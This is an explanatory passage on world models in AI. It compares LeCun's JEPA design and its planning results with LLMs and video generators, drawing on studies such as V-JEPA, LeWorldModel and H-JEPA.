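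So the network had a situation model and used it. It even had something like an action predictor, since each Othello move changes the board and the network had to keep track of the changes. But an Othello board has only 64 squares, and the rules fully determine how each move changes it.

Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues set a harder test in 2025. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes the best-known part, which recalls Kepler, who could predict where a planet would go, and Newton, who later explained why. The researchers trained a transformer to predict orbits, then tested whether it had also learned Newton's mechanics. It predicted orbits well but had not learned the mechanics. When they adapted it to a new task about forces, it failed to apply the law of gravitation and seemed to rely on rules of thumb that held only for that task.

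MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports similar results for simpler worlds. In a toy problem about lily pads, the models came close to the true layout when there were two or three possible states, but became less accurate as the number grew. In Othello, they predicted legal moves accurately but were bad at inferring the whole arrangement of the pieces.

This is compatible with Li's result. A probe finds information that is present in a network, while Vafa and colleagues examined what a network relies on when it has to learn something new. Training a network only to name a legal move does little to make it distinguish between different boards that allow the same next moves, because the same answers are correct for both.

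The orbit experiment counts against the strong version of Hinton's argument, because in this case the network predicted very well without understanding. It gives little support to LeCun's alternative, though. The network was small and had trained only on orbits, and any system that learns only by watching might fail the same test. Kepler didn't find the law of gravitation either. In the 2022 interview, LeCun said that having the agent's own actions as input pushes a world model to learn what causes what. An observer can't act on planets, so the orbit data offered no such help.

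### Impossible videos

The most direct comparison between LeCun's approach and its rivals comes from his own group at Meta. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that break the rules of physics, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The researchers used pairs of videos that were alike except that one contained an impossible event, and tested whether a model could identify that video. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

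Researchers tested V-JEPA, a video model of LeCun's design that predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of a clip rather than its pixels. They measured its "surprise" as the distance between the representation it predicted and the one the actual frames produced. V-JEPA picked out the physically impossible video 98% of the time on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal LLMs, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only marginally better than untrained networks.

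The 98% is impressive, and on a private IntPhys test V-JEPA matched or beat people recruited online. The other two scores are much closer to chance. V-JEPA was good at detecting when objects vanished or changed shape. A version trained on a single video dataset did not do significantly better than untrained networks on solidity, collisions or colour constancy, or on gravity in one of the two test sets that covered it. The researchers suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to follow such events.

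The comparison with LLMs is also uneven because the researchers tested the models differently. They measured V-JEPA's prediction error directly. The LLMs produce only text, so the researchers gave them both videos and prompted them to identify the impossible one. A model might detect the anomaly internally and still answer incorrectly. Garrido and colleagues write that their results do not mean that LLMs or pixel predictors cannot learn intuitive physics. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so its score doesn't show how Gemini 4 would perform.

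V-JEPA scored above chance on IntPhys after training on 128 hours of video, under 1% of a four-year-old's waking life, and scored highly with 1,289 hours. If so little video is enough to learn that objects persist, the child's 10^15 bytes of data can't be what matters most. This supports LeCun's view that what a network has to predict is decisive, but it weakens his argument about data volume, which rests on his best-known calculation.

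### Predicting pixels

To explain why it matters whether a model predicts pixels or something more abstract, LeCun usually describes a camera panning across a room. A model can predict that there will be more wall and perhaps a lamp, but not what the painting on the wall looks like or how the carpet is woven. If training penalises the model for every wrong pixel, most of the training goes toward details that nobody could predict. A model that must give a single answer does best by averaging all the possible rooms, which produces a blurry image.

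LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues at Meta had spent ten years trying to learn good representations by predicting pixels, using several kinds of network, and that it had been "a complete failure". Networks trained to reconstruct damaged images learned worse features for recognising objects than the same networks trained with labels. Methods that compared representations worked much better. According to Stellar Moments, Marc Pollefeys, a computer vision researcher at ETH Zurich, objected at Davos that predicting pixels can work for narrow manipulation tasks from known starting positions, and LeCun answered "absolutely no way in hell".

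LeCun's argument that nobody can usefully give a probability to every possible next frame has held up poorly, because diffusion models generate video without listing the possibilities. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible clip remains, and different noise leads to a different clip. A carpet in the clip looks sharp because the model generates one specific carpet, not an average of many. Google DeepMind's Genie models also take a user's actions as input and predict what follows, so the user can move around in the scene as the model generates it. By LeCun's definition, that makes them world models, even if they work in a way he considers wasteful.

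*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 200 works published up to June 2026 and compared models that generate virtual worlds with traditional simulators, such as the physics engines in computer games. It found that generated worlds can already replace a simulator for specific uses that need interaction and control. But objects still appear or vanish without cause, shapes drift over long sequences, and collisions go wrong. The paper's explanation is close to LeCun's, that these models learn which events usually follow others in their training videos but not the physical laws behind them.

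That doesn't show that predicting representations would do better. Of the 163 working systems in the review, only five were JEPA models, compared with 63 diffusion models, so there is much less evidence about how LeCun's design fails. Across all approaches, only six of the 163 papers describe a system that lets a program read the state of an object or a physical quantity while the system is running, such as where a cup is or how fast it is moving.

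The VideoMAEv2 result doesn't settle the question either, because that model fills in hidden parts of a clip and isn't a modern generator. A better test would give a diffusion model and a JEPA the same videos and actions, then compare how useful their predictions are for choosing what to do. Wang and colleagues note that in some generators the same action has different visual consequences at different times, which would matter a great deal in such a test. A robot using one of these generators to compare two plans might prefer one only because the cup happened to stay on the table in that prediction.

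## LeCun's alternative: planning with a learned world model

A robot can choose between two plans by predicting whether a cup will stay on the table under each one, without predicting a whole video of the cup. LeCun's 2022 paper proposes a design for a machine that plans with predictions of this kind. He writes that other people had already formulated almost all of the ideas and that he was proposing a way to fit them together. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks much of the work is his. According to DEV Community, he traces the term "world model" for a predictor network to his own 1990 report and calls LeCun's central proposal "essentially identical" to a system he co-developed in 1992.

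### Six modules and two modes

The machine has six modules:

- Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the current state of the world.
- The world model predicts which states would follow from imagined actions.
- The cost module rates each state with a single number, which is higher the worse the state is for the machine. One part, the intrinsic cost, never changes. The other, the critic, learns to predict future costs.
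- Short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states together with their costs.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for the one with the lowest total cost.
- The configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task and sets subgoals.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be permanent so that the machine can't drift into bad behaviour, and he would add guardrail costs that penalize harmful plans. But a guardrail can only rule out harm that the world model predicts.

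In the fast mode, the actor chooses an action directly from the perceived state. In the slow mode, it proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, the cost module adds up the costs, and the actor revises the sequence until it finds one with a low total cost. Slow planning occupies the whole system, so LeCun would train the fast mode to imitate the slow mode's plans. People do something similar when they learn to drive and no longer have to think about every gear change.

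In his April 2026 lecture slides, *World Models*, LeCun assigns all LLM-based agents to the fast mode, saying they have "no way to imagine the effect of actions". That is hard to reconcile with reasoning models, which can write out a plan, find a fault in it and drop it before they act.

LeCun's design is meant to address both of his reasons for thinking that scaling up LLMs is not enough. Its world model handles video by predicting a representation that can leave out unpredictable detail, and its actor and cost module supply the search he thinks LLMs lack. His 2022 claim that specifying a goal on the fly was "essentially impossible" in LLMs now looks wrong, since people routinely give LLM agents new goals by typing them.

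### How a JEPA learns

LeCun calls his type of world model a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). To train one on recordings of a robot, a computer repeats four steps:

1. An encoder E turns the observation at step k, o_k, such as a camera image, into a representation E(o_k), which is a list of numbers.
2. A predictor P takes this list and the robot's action a_k, and predicts the representation of the next observation.
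3. The encoder processes the observation that actually came next, o_{k+1}, and the computer measures the squared distance between the predicted and actual representations.
4. The computer adds a penalty R(E) for representations that are too alike, then adjusts both networks to reduce the total.

In nearly the notation of Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, the quantity to minimise, averaged over the recordings, is

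||P(E(o_k), a_k) − E(o_{k+1})||² + λR(E)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Without the penalty, the system could easily reach zero error without learning anything, a failure called collapse. This would happen if the encoder turned every image into a list of zeros and the predictor always predicted zeros. A network that predicts pixels can't collapse this way, because it can't change the pixels it has to match.

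*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents collapse with a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the representations to spread out in a Gaussian distribution, with a bell curve in every direction. This is difficult to check directly when each representation has 192 numbers, so SIGReg projects the representations onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each form a bell curve. The test is sound in principle because a distribution whose projections are all Gaussian must itself be Gaussian. The closest earlier method had seven loss terms and six weights to tune, while LeWorldModel has two terms and, in practice, only λ to tune.

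The formula leaves out z, an extra input that lets the predictor in the 2022 design represent more than one future. LeCun's example is a car approaching a fork. Nobody can tell from the road which way the driver will turn, so z is 0 for left and 1 for right. LeWorldModel has no z, so if cars turn left half the time, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of the two outcomes, which may not correspond to any real position of a car. LeCun sees the same problem in blurry video. A JEPA without z avoids it for carpets and leaves, which the encoder can ignore, but not for unpredictable things that matter, such as which way the car turns.

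### How it plans

To plan, the system encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal as representations. It predicts the results of a possible sequence of actions one step at a time, feeding each predicted representation back into the predictor to get the next one. It searches for the sequence whose last predicted representation is closest to that of the goal. Then it carries out the first action, or the first few, takes a new camera image and plans again.

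Suppose a robot at (0,0) on a grid has to reach (2,0), and there is a wall at (1,0). It can move one square up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it is. If it looks only one step ahead, it gets stuck, because no move brings it closer to the goal. Moving right leaves its distance at 2, moving up or down increases it to about 2.24, and moving left increases it to 3.

If the robot looks four steps ahead, it has 4^4 = 256 sequences of moves to compare. One of them (up, right, right, down) leads through (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1) to the goal. The robot moves up, looks again and plans the rest from (0,1).

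Now suppose the wall is missing from the model. The model predicts that two moves to the right will reach the goal, so the robot chooses this shorter route and walks into the wall. It is still at (0,0), so it makes the same plan and walks into the wall again. Replanning doesn't help unless the robot also corrects its model. In LeCun's design, the machine can do this by comparing what it predicted with what it then observes and learning from the difference.

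A longer wall would be harder to plan around, even with a perfect model. If it ran from (1,−5) to (1,5), the robot would have to look 13 steps ahead to find a sequence that ended closer to the goal than it started, and there are about 67 million sequences of that length.

One remedy is to measure distance by the number of moves needed to reach the goal. With the short wall, (0,0) is then 4 away and (0,1) is 3 away, so looking one step ahead is enough. In *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026), Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, trained representations to behave roughly like this. They tested them in a simulated square room divided by a wall with a door in it, and in small mazes that the system had not trained on. A standard JEPA reached the goal in 55% of room trials when it took small steps, 89% when it took larger ones, and 54% of maze trials. The best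 new version reached it in 71%, 96% and 63%, so it still failed in more than a third of the maze trials, even though the mazes fit on a four-by-four grid.

LeWorldModel plans by trial and error. It samples many sequences of actions, keeps the best, samples more like them and repeats. LeCun calls this kind of search wasteful in LLMs. His own group's planner can use the same kind of search because its model is tiny and predicts short lists of numbers, so each prediction takes little computation.

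### What these systems can do

The largest demonstration on real robots is in *V-JEPA 2*, by Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025). They first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about actions. They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Without further training, the system controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no data, and picked up and moved unfamiliar objects. Meta reported success in 65–80% of these trials, with about 16 seconds of planning per action.

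The system needed only 62 hours of robot data, which is impressive and supports LeCun's view that machines can learn much of what they need by watching. But it was also trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. The four-year-old is much better at handling cups, so the system still learns far more slowly than a child.

Assran and colleagues also did part of the planning themselves. They gave the robot its goals as images, and for pick-and-place they divided the task into subgoals. An image works well for "put the cup there", but many goals have no obvious picture, such as "find out why the dishwasher leaks", which an LLM can at least be given in words.

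LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large ready-made vision network, and needs less than a second per plan. Its four standard tasks are all simulated. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, report these success rates, including those of their own improved version:

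| Task | What the system has to do | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel | Fast LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | Move from one room to another | 100% | 87% | 98% |
| Reacher | Bring a two-jointed arm into a given position | 79% | 86% | 88% |
| Push-T | Push a block into a given position | 74% | 96% | 96% |
| Cube | Move a cube with a robot arm | 86% | 74% | 80% |

These tasks are very simple. The first amounts to finding a door, and all of them are far easier than clearing a dinner table. Surprisingly, LeWorldModel does worse than DINO-WM on the easiest one. Maes and colleagues suspect that the task's environment varies in too few ways for the model's representations to match the Gaussian distribution that SIGReg pushes them toward.

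The scores are also sensitive to how the test is set up. In October 2026, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues tested ready-made versions of LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on picking up a cube and placing it between 7.5 and 43 centimetres away, in the same simulated environment as the Cube task. Both succeeded at most 12% of the time at the shortest distance and never at longer ones. The most likely reason the scores in the table are higher is that the standard test sets much nearer goals.

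They had more success when each action was a complete skill, such as stacking one block on another, so that one prediction covered the whole movement. With labels for the skills and hand-written rules about when each was possible, the system solved over 90% of tasks that needed up to six skills, though much of that success came from the rules. A version that learned its own codes for the skills did as well on single skills, but on tasks of two to five skills its success rate was only half to three quarters of the labelled version's.

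Every version became unreliable beyond six skills, more because of the search than the world model. On one task that needed 14 skills, the world model gave the best plan an error of 7 to 20, compared with about 300 for random plans, so it could identify a good plan. But the search kept discarding plans whose early moves brought the blocks no closer to their goal, as in the example of the robot at the wall. Searching eight times as widely didn't fix this.

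### Errors in a rollout

LeCun's slides describe multi-step planning as a world model "applied auto-regressively in representation space". The predictor takes its own output as input, as an LLM does, so his (1 − e)^n argument about LLMs also applies to his proposal. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors accumulate over longer rollouts and list short planning horizons as a limitation.

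The usual reply is frequent replanning. If the robot looks again after a few actions, its next plan starts from what the camera shows, so earlier prediction errors don't carry over. This is a good reply, but it also works for an LLM agent that runs its code and reads the error message. And replanning comes too late when the first action can't be undone, such as knocking the cup over the edge.

Another reply is to make fewer predictions. When Matoses Gimenez and colleagues planned in short arm movements, one skill took 38 predictions, so a task of 14 skills would take 532. Predicting the result of each whole skill instead would take only 14. If each prediction has a 1% chance of a fatal error, LeCun's formula gives a 0.5% chance of getting through 532 predictions and an 87% chance of getting through 14. This comparison overstates the advantage of longer steps, since predicting the result of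 a whole skill is presumably harder than predicting one small movement.

Gao and Xu avoid the chain by using a model that predicts the state after any number of planned actions directly from the last real observation. This raised the average success rate from 85.8% to 90.5% and halved the planning time. Because a planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, it tends to pick plans whose outcomes the model overrates. To partly correct for this, Gao and Xu predicted each plan's outcome both directly and in two stages, and penalised plans whose two predictions differed, which raised the average to 92.0%.

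Feeding a model's outputs back into it can't by itself make a system fail, or LeCun's design, which also does this, would fail too. How well a system handles errors depends on how soon something outside the model corrects them. A robot has an advantage over an LLM writing a long legal opinion, because camera images can correct its predictions many times a minute.

### From New York to Paris

Longer steps lead naturally to hierarchical planning, which LeCun usually explains with a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. At the top level, he measures the distance to Paris and plans to get to an airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport becomes the goal of the level below, where he plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Going down to the street becomes the goal of the next level, and so on down to individual muscles. In the 2022 paper, where the example is commuting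 to work, a high-level "action" is a condition that the level below has to meet.

Without levels, the trip would be impossible to plan. At 20 muscle commands a second, ten hours of travel would require 720,000 commands, and many would depend on things nobody can know before leaving the office, such as where the taxi will stop. The top level can omit these details because its representation is less detailed and its predictions cover longer periods.

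The 2022 paper left much of this open. LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the design and did not specify exactly how it should find subgoals. He also didn't know whether anyone could train a hierarchical JEPA from video, and he described his account of short-term memory as somewhat fuzzy.

Researchers have since built part of the hierarchy. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) combines a coarse model that predicts far ahead with a fine one that predicts the near future. A search using the coarse model finds intermediate states, which become the goals for planning with the fine one, so no separate module has to learn to set subgoals. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds the same scheme to LeWorldModel.

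Both use one kind of representation for all levels. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), which LeCun co-authored, came closer to the original idea by giving higher levels more abstract representations. In a simulated maze, three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and needed less computing power than a single level. The method also improved planning in a test that used recordings of real robots rather than a moving robot.

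The jump from 18% to 73% is the best evidence so far that hierarchy helps in the way LeCun predicted. But a waypoint in a maze is a much simpler subgoal than "get to an airport", which requires knowing that airports exist and what they are for. Any current chatbot can produce the higher-level steps of the Paris plan, and LeCun conceded in 2024 that LLMs can plan at levels that can be described in words. JEPA planners have so far made progress only at the lower levels. An LLM that sets the subgoals for a JEPA might therefore work sooner than a JEPA that does all the planning, although LeCun advises in his slides that anyone interested in human-level AI should not work on LLMs.

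### AMI Labs

AMI, short for Advanced Machine Intelligence, is a company based in Paris that announced about $1 billion in funding in March 2026. According to LeCun's slides, it wants to build agents that have persistent memory, plan hierarchically and carry out new tasks without training. In the long run it aims to become "the main provider of intelligent systems".

The slides also list industries where the approach might be useful earlier, such as aerospace, manufacturing and healthcare. A modern jet engine has over 1,000 sensors, and an Airbus A380 has about 25,000. LeCun wants to train world models on readings from such sensors to predict how a machine will respond to an intervention. These machines may suit his approach better than household robots do. Hardly any text describes what thousands of sensors read from moment to moment, so an LLM has little to learn from. Engineers also need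 to know how a change will affect the engine, but they don't need a prediction for every sensor.

The company does not appear to have released a commercial product by December 2026. LeCun and his collaborators have released research, including the code for H-JEPA, but none of the published systems yet combines all six modules of the 2022 design.
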